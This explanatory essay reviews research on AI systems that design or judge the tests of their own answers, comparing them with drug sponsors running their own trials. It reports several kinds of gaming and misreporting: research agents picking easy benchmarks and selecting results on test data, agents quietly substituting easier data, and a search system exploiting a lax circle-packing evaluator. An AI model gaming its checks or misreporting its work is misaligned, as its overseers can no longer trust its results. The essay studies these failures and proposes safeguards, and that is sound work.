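In one task, the agent had to test a function in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The function processes incoming mail according to a user's rules. The graders created the broken version by replacing everything inside the function with "return 0", and GPT-5.4's tests still passed.

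The agent had picked a mailbox in which the program had already seen every message. Its test checked that the function returned zero, that a call counter was at zero and that the mailbox still held two messages. A correct function would pass this test, but so would a function that does nothing. The reference solution used mailboxes in which the function had something to do. In one of them, it had to delete messages, reducing the number from three to one, so a function that did nothing would fail.

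This is like testing a drug on people who don't need treatment. A placebo arm would show that such patients do equally well without the drug, but a software test has no such comparison unless somebody deliberately breaks the code and checks whether the test still passes.

Raghavendra and colleagues found the same weakness in other failed submissions. Agents mostly tested what a function should do in ordinary use, and rarely tested what it should not do or should leave unchanged. The agent had not written the function it was testing, so it had no answer of its own to favour, and the natural explanation is that it wrote weak tests. GPT-5.4 now has successors, and newer systems may avoid this particular mistake, since one family of models scored higher on the benchmark with each release between August 2025 and April 2026.

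### When the answer and the test share a mistake

Besides being weak at writing tests, an agent may have a further problem when it tests its own work. It has usually just written the code, and it may assume that what the code does is what it should do. If the delivery-date function returns 25 December, the agent may write a test that expects 25 December.

Xu and Wu describe two studies in which seeing incorrect code seems to have made a model's tests worse. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after a model had seen an incorrect program caught fewer faults than tests written independently, and Huang and colleagues found a similar effect. A general lack of skill can't explain the difference, because it should affect the tests equally whether or not the model has seen the code.

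The model may have copied the mistake from the code with nothing to indicate that it was a mistake, so this doesn't show that the model was protecting the answer. Someone who misreads a recipe and then checks the dish against the same misreading would miss the error in much the same way.

The 370 checks in Xu and Wu's experiment that failed on both the faulty code and the developers' fix are harder to interpret. They make up 27 percent of the checks that could distinguish the faulty code from the agent's patch. All of them passed on the agent's patch, so a project that used them to choose between that patch and the developers' fix would choose the agent's patch. In a drug trial, this would be like defining success by an outcome that only the sponsor's drug affects.

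But the same pattern can arise without any bias towards the agent's own answer. A check might require the exact wording of an error message where several wordings would be fine. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-sol also wrote overly strict tests when it had no patch of its own to match. Some of the 370 checks probably have the same cause, and Xu and Wu's design can't show how many reflect a shared misunderstanding instead.

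### Do research agents pick easy benchmarks?

The clearest test of whether AI systems choose evaluations that favour their own answers comes from research agents. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can take a research question, run experiments and write a paper without human help.

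The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. A program had to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. The researchers built 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, which ranged from very easy to very hard. They gave the benchmarks meaningless names, shuffled their order for every run and asked each system to choose four to test its method on.

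In one condition, the systems also saw the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each benchmark. Luo and colleagues made up these scores, setting them higher for easier benchmarks. In the control condition, the systems saw no scores, so they could not tell which benchmarks were easy. The researchers ran each system 1,000 times per condition.

The AI Scientist v2 named specific benchmarks in 308 of its research plans without scores and in 350 with them. Its choices changed sharply.

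| Benchmarks chosen | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| With scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

Without scores, the system chose about evenly among the benchmarks, so the scores must have caused the shift towards easy ones. A general lack of skill in designing tests wouldn't explain that shift. Neither would a misunderstanding shared by the answer and the test, because the system hadn't yet produced an answer.

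It is less certain that the system was looking for an easy win. A benchmark on which earlier methods scored 95 percent makes it easy to report a high score, but a new method can beat them by at most 5 points, compared with 40 on a benchmark where they scored 60 percent. A drug company trying to show that its product was better would prefer the weaker competitor, which here corresponds to the benchmark with lower scores. The system may instead have treated high scores as a sign that a benchmark was well established or worked properly. Whatever the reason, its methods would have been tested on easier problems than a fair selection would have given them.

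Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whether or not it saw the scores. Among the runs in which it made a choice, it did this in 82.4 percent with the scores and 79.6 percent without them. The order was random, so this habit favoured neither easy nor hard benchmarks. It is a bad way to choose a test, but it gives the system's own method no advantage.

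### Do they pick the measures and results that look best?

Luo and colleagues also looked for an equivalent of switching endpoints. They defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. They corrupted some of the correct answers in the test data so that a method would score worse on one measure than on the other. A system could then make its method look better by reporting only the higher score.

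They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately. The systems often chose a measure arbitrarily, and their choice could depend on which one the instructions mentioned first. The systems also sometimes replaced the measures they had been given. These habits would make a paper less reliable, but wouldn't consistently make its results look better.

A related experiment checked whether the two systems would cheat by training their methods on the test data. The researchers reversed 20 or 30 percent of the labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own data that was easier to handle, and they did not always report this in their papers. In one such run, Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent when the ceiling was 70. In another, it made its own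 dataset, according to the logs, to speed up training. A system can therefore weaken a test for convenience, even when nothing suggests that it was trying to raise its score.

The evidence of favourable selection is stronger at the reporting stage. Both systems run many experiments and use an internal scoring procedure to decide which to develop and report. Good practice is to make this choice on separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise the system may select a method that did well on the test only by chance.

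To see which results affected the scoring procedure, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so that the study with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. If the procedure ignored the test data, it should still have picked the same study. Instead, both systems' procedures systematically favoured studies with strong test results, even when their training and validation results were weak.

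This experiment isolates favourable choice well, because the researchers changed only how good each study looked on the test. It doesn't show that the language model inside the system had any motive to deceive. The system selected on the test results because the developers had built a procedure that could see them. The nearest equivalent in the drug literature is a company that runs many trials and publishes the best, rather than one that designs a single trial to succeed.

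A reader would struggle to notice any of this from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect the problems they had studied. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74 percent when it also saw the logs and the code. Both research systems date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so the findings may not apply to current models, though the same experiments would work just as well on them.

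### Separating the causes in one experiment

For coding agents, the best-supported explanation is that they write weak tests, since they do so even for code they didn't write. There is also some evidence that models write worse tests after seeing a wrong answer. None of the coding studies shows an agent choosing a test because its own patch would pass, but most of them weren't designed to find out whether agents do this.

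A more decisive experiment would have two systems, A and B, try to fix the same bugs and write tests for them. The researchers would then run each system's tests on both systems' wrong patches. Suppose A's tests pass 15 percent of B's wrong patches but 35 percent of A's own. Weak test-writing could explain the 15 percent. The extra 20 points might mean that A's mistakes are harder to catch, which the researchers could check with B's tests. If B's tests pass only 15 percent of A's wrong patches, A's tests are especially bad at catching A's own mistakes.

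The researchers could then have A write its tests before it writes the patch. A can't select tests to suit a patch that doesn't exist yet, so any gap that remains must come from how A understood the bug report. If the gap falls from 20 points to 5, seeing the patch accounts for the other 15. The researchers could use the logs to help work out why. An agent that ran a test, saw it fail and dropped it without fixing the fault would be choosing in its own favour, whereas one that never wrote such a test may only have repeated its mistake. Lu and colleagues' collection would be a good place to start, because it already includes patches from several of the models whose tests they evaluated.

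## What does the drug record predict for AI, and which safeguards carry over?

Drug makers design the trials of their own drugs and gain when those drugs pass. They also know the drugs better than the regulator does and can leave results unpublished. An AI system that specifies the test of its own answer is in a partly similar position. The more similar the positions are, the more we can learn from the drug record.

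### A stake that comes from training

An AI system earns nothing when people accept its answer, so any incentive to pass tests has to come from its training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent this way to repair bugs. A correct repair that passed the agent's own test scored at least 1.0. A wrong repair scored 0.2 if it passed the test and 0.1 if it failed. In one variant, another AI system wrote the test, and a correct repair that this test wrongly rejected scored only 0.1, less than a wrong repair that passed. Scores like these reward passing the test even when the repair is wrong, though much less than they reward a correct repair that passes.

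This agent could not change its tests. If developers scored a system in a similar way but also let it design the tests, training would probably push it towards easy tests, but this is an inference.

Developers can also train AI systems away from easy tests. Tao and colleagues trained a separate agent only to write tests, and gave it the full score only if its test accepted every correct repair in a sample and rejected every wrong one. A regulator can't retrain a drug company like this, so we can assume that a company wants its drug to pass. But whether an AI system leans towards easy tests depends on how its developers trained it.

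### Control, knowledge and reporting

An AI system often has more control over the test of its answer than a drug company has over its trial. Regulators and ethics committees can object to a trial before it starts. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that a coding agent may write the tests, choose the expected results, interpret the failures, change the code and then report that it is ready. A drug company can't change the molecule each time it fails to help a patient. If the tests of the delivery-date function include public holidays, changing the code until it passes will improve it, but if they include only ordinary weekdays, the agent will stop once the code works for weekdays, even if it gets holidays wrong.

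Users can also take control of testing away from an AI system more easily than regulators can take it away from a drug sponsor. A programmer who distrusts the system's ten test cases can have another system write ten more within minutes, whereas another pivotal trial would take years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

A drug company knows its drug well but can't be sure how a pivotal trial will turn out. An AI system, by contrast, can often run a test privately and propose it only if its answer passes, in which case the user learns almost nothing from the pass. This advantage is greatest in software and mathematics. A system that recommends a solvent to a chemist can't run the measurement itself, so it can only predict the result, as a drug company does.

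A regulator rarely knows a new drug better than its maker does, but the person judging an AI system's answer may know things the system doesn't. For example, the programmer knows whether the couriers work on public holidays, and the system may have to guess.

Selective reporting is possible with AI as well as in drug trials, since an AI system can run ten checks on its answer and report only one. But a computer can record all ten automatically, so the omitted results are easier to recover than those of an unpublished trial, provided that someone checks the record.

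The AI system is also not liable if a wrong answer passes. Its developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but this affects the system only if the developer changes it in response. A $50 million trial can discourage a company with a useless drug, but the price of a test doesn't discourage an AI system from trying.

Drug sponsors and AI systems that specify their own tests are most alike in their control over the test and least alike in their stake in the result. Predictions that depend only on this control therefore deserve more confidence than those that depend on a motive.

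### Five predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the drug record and the economic models.

| Prediction | Strength | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-specified tests pass more often than tests that others set for the same answers | Moderate | Both kinds of test pass equally often across many answers |
| Quality checklists miss the gap | Strong, for checklists that don't involve trying the test on wrong answers | The gap disappears when researchers drop the tests that score badly on the checklist |
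| Repeating the same test doesn't close the gap | Strong | Repeats catch as many missed errors as newly designed tests do |
| Bias moves to whichever choice is left free | Weak to moderate | Systems with a fixed outcome choose baselines and cases no more favourably than before |
| Unreported runs matter more as tests get cheaper | Strong in theory, unmeasured for answerers | Systems that test for free report results as representative as those of systems that pay for each test |

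Some evidence on pass rates comes from *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages. The agents' own final test passed in 73.8 percent of stages, but only 50.4 percent of all stages passed the hidden tests. An agent's own test was a poor predictor of the hidden results, since stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for stages that ended with a failing one. Easy self-tests don't account for the whole gap. In 18 percent of the stages that failed, the hidden tests did not compile, often because the agent had given something a different name or type than the tests expected.

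*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports more mixed results. Four models wrote tests from a specification alone, and the researchers ran these on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs. Only 56 percent of the test suites by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, accepted the correct program, yet its suites rejected just 13 percent of the wrong ones. We would expect this if the model's tests reflected its misunderstandings. But the 13 percent comes from only seven projects, with a confidence interval from 1 to 29 percent. The results also differ too much between models to support a general rule, since suites by another model, GLM-5.2, rejected 84 percent of wrong programs.

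Answers and tests tend to go wrong together. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examined a coding agent that wrote a repair and a test for the same bug in a single run. Both were wrong in 19.9 percent of cases, compared with the 10.6 percent expected if the errors were independent. The researchers suspect that the agent misread the bug report and carried the mistake into both. Some of the excess may arise simply because difficult bugs are harder both to repair and to test.

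The prediction about checklists has better support. One common measure of a software test is whether it runs the relevant code. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compared agents' tests with developers' tests by inserting small faults into programs. The best-performing agent wrote a test that passed on the working program in 82.8 percent of tasks. In 33.8 percent of tasks, its test also caught every fault that the developers' test caught. Of its tests that missed faults, 78 percent had run faulty code and still passed. Those tests would have passed a checklist that required only running the code, much as a well-run trial with a weak comparator passes a risk-of-bias assessment. *FeatureArc* likewise found that self-tests could address every listed criterion and still miss what the specification required.

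Repeating a test doesn't help if each new test misses the same errors as the old one. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents built verifiers, which are programs that decide whether an answer is acceptable. Some verifiers contained requirements that the task didn't justify. The researchers examined 16 of these, and for eight of them the agents had tried the verifier only on answers that already met the unjustified requirement, so more tests of that kind would also have passed. These verifiers' fault was rejecting good answers rather than accepting bad ones, but repetition fails for the same reason in both cases.

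There is less evidence that bias moves to whichever parts of a test remain unrestricted. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an AI system that searched for ways to pack circles into a space. At first its evaluator did not check whether the circles overlapped or crossed the boundary, and the system found high-scoring packings that an outside evaluator scored at zero. A repair added both checks but still allowed overlaps 10,000 times larger than the task allowed, and the system exploited that too. This is one example, and the system was exploiting a test rather than designing one. The drug record is also inconclusive. Registration fixes the endpoint and leaves the choice of comparator and dose open, but none of the drug studies in the earlier sections shows that companies responded by choosing weaker comparators.

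The prediction about unreported runs follows mostly from arithmetic. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried 11 ways of asking language models about data with no real effect. In one task, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which of two days each person had eaten fewer calories. The later day was truly lower about half the time, and the researchers counted a false finding if the model chose it in at least 53 percent of pairs. A model that guessed would do so about 31 percent of the time. In 11 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false finding would be

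1 − 0.69¹¹ ≈ 98%.

The real attempts used the same diaries, so they were not independent. Still, four of the six newest models produced a false finding under at least one of the 11 methods, and a researcher could run all 11 in an afternoon and report only one.

### An experiment on the same answers

Oostrom compared trials of the same two drugs that had different funders. Researchers could make the equivalent comparison for AI by extending the previous section's coding experiment to include correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose systems A and B each answer the same questions, then write tests for both sets of answers without knowing how the tests will turn out. The researchers run every test on every answer and find these pass rates.

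| | A's tests | B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 85% | 65% |
| B's answers | 70% | 60% |

A's answers do 20 points better on A's tests than on B's. But B's answers also do 10 points better on A's tests, so half of the gap could simply mean that A writes easier tests for everybody. The other 10 points are the combined advantage that the two systems get from testing their own answers, or 5 points each on average. With more systems, researchers could fit the same kind of model as Oostrom:

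pass rate = baseline for the answers + baseline for the test writer + β × own answer.

Here β is 5 points. Detecting it with the same significance level and power as the blood pressure trial would take roughly 850 answers from each system, if the results are independent. This would be much less work than a drug trial.

The researchers would also need to know which answers were correct. An advantage among wrong answers raises the false-pass rate, but an advantage among correct answers may be harmless because other systems' tests can be too strict. The researchers could also tell a system that its own answer came from someone else. If the advantage remained, a shared misunderstanding would be the likelier cause, because the system would have no apparent reason to protect the answer.

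Sion and April have come closest to this experiment. In a preregistered study, a coding agent built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote its own tests. A verifier, which was the same model without the builder's conversation, then wrote a second set. The researchers ran both sets on 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault. The builder's tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults on average, and the verifier's caught 95.4 percent. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults and the builder's on one, with no difference on the other 34.

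However, all of the builder's finished programs were correct, so the study can't show whether the builder's tests would have missed its own mistakes. It does show that a builder can get something right and fail to test it. The builder correctly tied certain payment keys to the user rather than to a login session, for example, but none of its tests would have failed if a later change had broken this. The verifier also used about 126,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per service. A verifier that used about half as many, and never saw the program, still caught 90.6 percent. This suggests a fresh start helps, although Sion and April had not planned this comparison as a main test.

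### Fixing the test before the result is known

Preregistration works for drug trials because the patients' results don't exist when the trial is registered. An AI system that already has its answer can run a test privately and then register it, so it should write the test before it produces the answer.

In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent wrote a test for a bug before touching the code. After each repair, the system generated wrong variants of the repair and had the agent tighten any test that accepted too many of them. With GPT-5-mini, this method repaired 69.4 percent of bugs, compared with 61.4 percent when the agent wrote the repair and test together, as is usual. Writing the test first gave no improvement without the tightening (61.0 percent). Tightening without writing the test first repaired 62.4 percent of bugs. The full method cost $0.84 per bug instead of $0.56. It can still fail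 if the agent misreads the bug report before writing the test and the repair.

Committing in advance is harder when the test relies on a language model to judge or label something. A researcher can try many prompt wordings on an existing model, then register the one that gives the desired result. Anyone who reruns that wording on the same model may get the same result, which looks like a replication. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration names the eligible model families, the exact prompts, the analysis and the rules for discarding invalid output.

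They tested this on the food diaries and on a second task, in which models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers treated all the reviews as human-written because language models were not yet widely available. When a method gave a false finding on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 32 of 44 cases with the diaries and 17 of 23 with the reviews. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven methods had given false findings on the last model before registration, and six of them did not give one on the first eligible model released afterwards.

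The procedure blocked 73 percent of the false diary findings, but a model that guessed would miss the 53 percent mark about 69 percent of the time. Many of the findings it blocked may therefore have been lucky results, which fresh data would also have exposed. Only two of the diary results reached 59 percent, the level a conventional test on 100 pairs would require. The study provides less evidence about how well the procedure would stop a method that strongly and consistently pushes models towards one answer.

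Some of the researchers' other checks are more reassuring. Even when a dishonest researcher registered the most promising method, at least 60 percent of false findings failed to carry over. At least half failed to carry over when all the models came from one company. When Thomas and colleagues built a real difference into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

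The main drawback is the wait for a new model, a median of about ten days, which is reasonable for a research paper but too long for a programmer who needs a function today. A dishonest researcher could also register many procedures and reveal only the one that worked. Some registries block near-duplicates or publish every registration after a delay, though publishing helps only if people check the registrations.

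### Recording every run

Recording every test an AI system runs takes very little effort, but reading the record takes time and skill. A record kept by the system itself also leaves out any tests it ran elsewhere, so the software around the system should do the recording.

Even a complete record can mislead. Sion and April at first counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid because a correct program failed them. They later found that their own software had run 282 of those tests incorrectly. A builder helped expose the error by refusing to change its code and explaining why the code had not caused the failures. Someone who only counted failures would have blamed the tests or the program.

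When a system runs many tests, it also helps to reserve one for final confirmation. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited its own model to get better at simulated household tasks. It could try its edits on practice tasks, but it could keep an edit only if a single test on tasks reserved until then confirmed the improvement. It dropped one edit that had increased the number of completed tasks in its small tests because the reserved tasks did not confirm the gain. The one edit it kept in four rounds raised its completion rate on new tasks from 41.6 to 45.2 percent. Reserved tasks lose their value if the agent can test its edits on them repeatedly, so somebody has to keep supplying new ones.

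### Letting someone else name the baseline and outcome

Germany's Federal Joint Committee names the treatment that a new drug has to be compared with, and a user can likewise name the comparison for an AI system. Someone who wants a better sales forecast could require the system to have a lower average error than the company's current method over the next six months. This would prevent the system from choosing a weak baseline, such as last year's average.

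Sion and April propose a formal version, which they call a verification contract. It lists each thing the program must do and the evidence that would show it does, and a person approves it before any code exists. Their study did not test contracts. A contract would take a person's time and require them to know what matters, but the chemist who needs help choosing a solvent may also need help choosing the measurement.

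An AI system can make the job easier by pointing out what the user has left undecided. In Sion and April's study, a verifier that read the specification before seeing the program raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs. It often asked about gaps the researchers had left deliberately, but the builder never asked about them. No system asked whether an administrator should be able to read everyone's documents, which was the researchers' own example of an open question. If the user fixes only the baseline and outcome, the answerer can still choose the test cases and the rival method's settings.

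### Requiring the test to fail wrong answers

A known wrong answer can show whether an AI system's test has assay sensitivity, as a placebo arm does for a drug trial. Before trusting the proposed measurement, the chemist could try it on a product made with a solvent known to leave impurities. If the measurement shows that product as pure, it can't be used to check the system's answer.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* took tests that four AI methods had written for software bugs, ran them on the developers' correct repair and on plausible wrong ones, and then gave each test to a coding agent as guidance.

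| Kind of test | Pairs of bug and test | Repaired without the test | Repaired with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the correct repair and few wrong ones | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Accepts the correct repair and many wrong ones | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the correct repair | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

All the tests in the first two rows failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair, which is the usual standard for such tests. But only those that also rejected most wrong repairs helped the agent. According to Xu and Wu, one reason the usual standard isn't enough is that a test may cover only one of the ways a bug appears.

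This safeguard is cheap for software, where generating the wrong variants made up 9.5 percent of the cost of the method described above. It is more expensive in a laboratory, where every wrong answer needs its own measurement. It also catches only the kinds of error someone thought to include, and in this study the wrong repairs came from a language model. It can't show that a test is too strict, because a test that rejects everything will reject every wrong answer. To detect that, people need a known correct answer, which they seldom have for a new question.

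### Giving the test to a separate system

Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic to separate the two jobs completely. A test agent receives the bug report and the faulty code, but not the repair. It has up to five attempts to write a test that fails on the faulty code. The software then freezes the test. A repair agent can change only the program. It receives the test's result after each attempt and can revise its repair up to five times. It may submit a repair that fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong.

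Both agents were separately trained copies of the same small open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows the share of bugs the repair agent fixed, as measured by the official SWE-bench Verified tests.

| Who wrote the frozen test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
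| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Contributors to the software projects | 69.4% | 77.6% |

A separate test agent made results worse before it was trained. Only 22 percent of its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair, so it often misled the repair agent. Training raised that share to 62 percent, and the tests became useful. The rise from 61.2 to 72.6 percent combines the effects of better tests, a better repair agent and extra computing time, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

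The results don't show that separation itself helped. Tao and colleagues compare five sources of tests, but the repair agent doesn't write a frozen test for its own work in any of them. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from having another system write the test and how much from having a good test at all.

They also warn that their agents are only partly independent. Neither agent sees the other's reasoning, and the repair agent can't edit the test, but both can misread the bug report in the same way. If the report doesn't mention that a list may be empty, both may overlook that case. Using a model from another company might reduce such shared errors, but in Sion and April's study, a verifier from another company caught 85.1 percent of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. That study tried only one alternative model, which may have been worse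 at writing tests.

Separation can also deprive the test writer of useful knowledge. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 72.3 percent of tests met the usual standard when the agent also worked on the repair, compared with 60.5 percent when it wrote only the test. The agent seems to learn what to test by repairing the bug, much as a drug's maker learns which dose to use.

A separate verifier can also block good work. Sion and April's verifier would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs if the failures it reported had counted automatically. After they corrected their software, it would still have blocked eight, and the number fell to two when they excluded the tests that were wrong. This safeguard therefore needs a person, or another reliable check, to settle disputes between the builder and the verifier.

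### Letting a validator revise its own test

A frozen test can be wrong, so some systems let the test writer change it. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes iCAT-agent, in which a validator writes tests from the bug report while another agent works on the repair. The repair agent learns whether it passed and what failed, but never sees the tests. If the same failure keeps recurring, the validator considers whether its test is at fault. The validator is instructed to make tests more thorough and not to weaken them to let a failing repair pass.

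In one case, the validator noticed after several failures that its test had overwritten a program's settings and deleted a default value the program needed. It corrected the test instead of rejecting the repair again. The correction was justified, but it shows that the rule against weakening tests can't be absolute, because a test that wrongly rejects good repairs has to be loosened. The safeguard relies on the validator to tell a bad test from a bad repair that keeps failing. A regulator has to make a similar judgment when a drug company asks to change its endpoint halfway through a trial.

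On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems, iCAT-agent solved 67.4 percent of the tasks and Claude Code solved 61.1 percent, both using GPT-5.4. iCAT-agent also cost less, at $1.49 per task compared with $2.67. These figures are for the whole system, which also explores the code and limits communication between agents, so they don't show whether revising the tests helped.

Repeated revision may also make a judge more lenient. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), AI agents and the AI reviewers that judge them evolve together. The system replaced its code reviewer three times, and each new reviewer counted fewer things as failures. One was instructed to favor a pass when the evidence was balanced. This may have been an improvement if earlier reviewers had rejected good code. The researchers scored the reviewers against known results, and without such a check nobody could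 tell whether a new reviewer was fairer or just more lenient.

The circle-packing system had a stricter rule for changing its evaluator. It accepted a revised evaluator only if the revision resolved some of the current one's disagreements with an outside evaluator and made no new errors. The system consulted the outside evaluator only occasionally, which helps when outside checks are slow or expensive. But the rule requires an outside evaluator that people already trust, and many questions that people ask AI systems don't have one.
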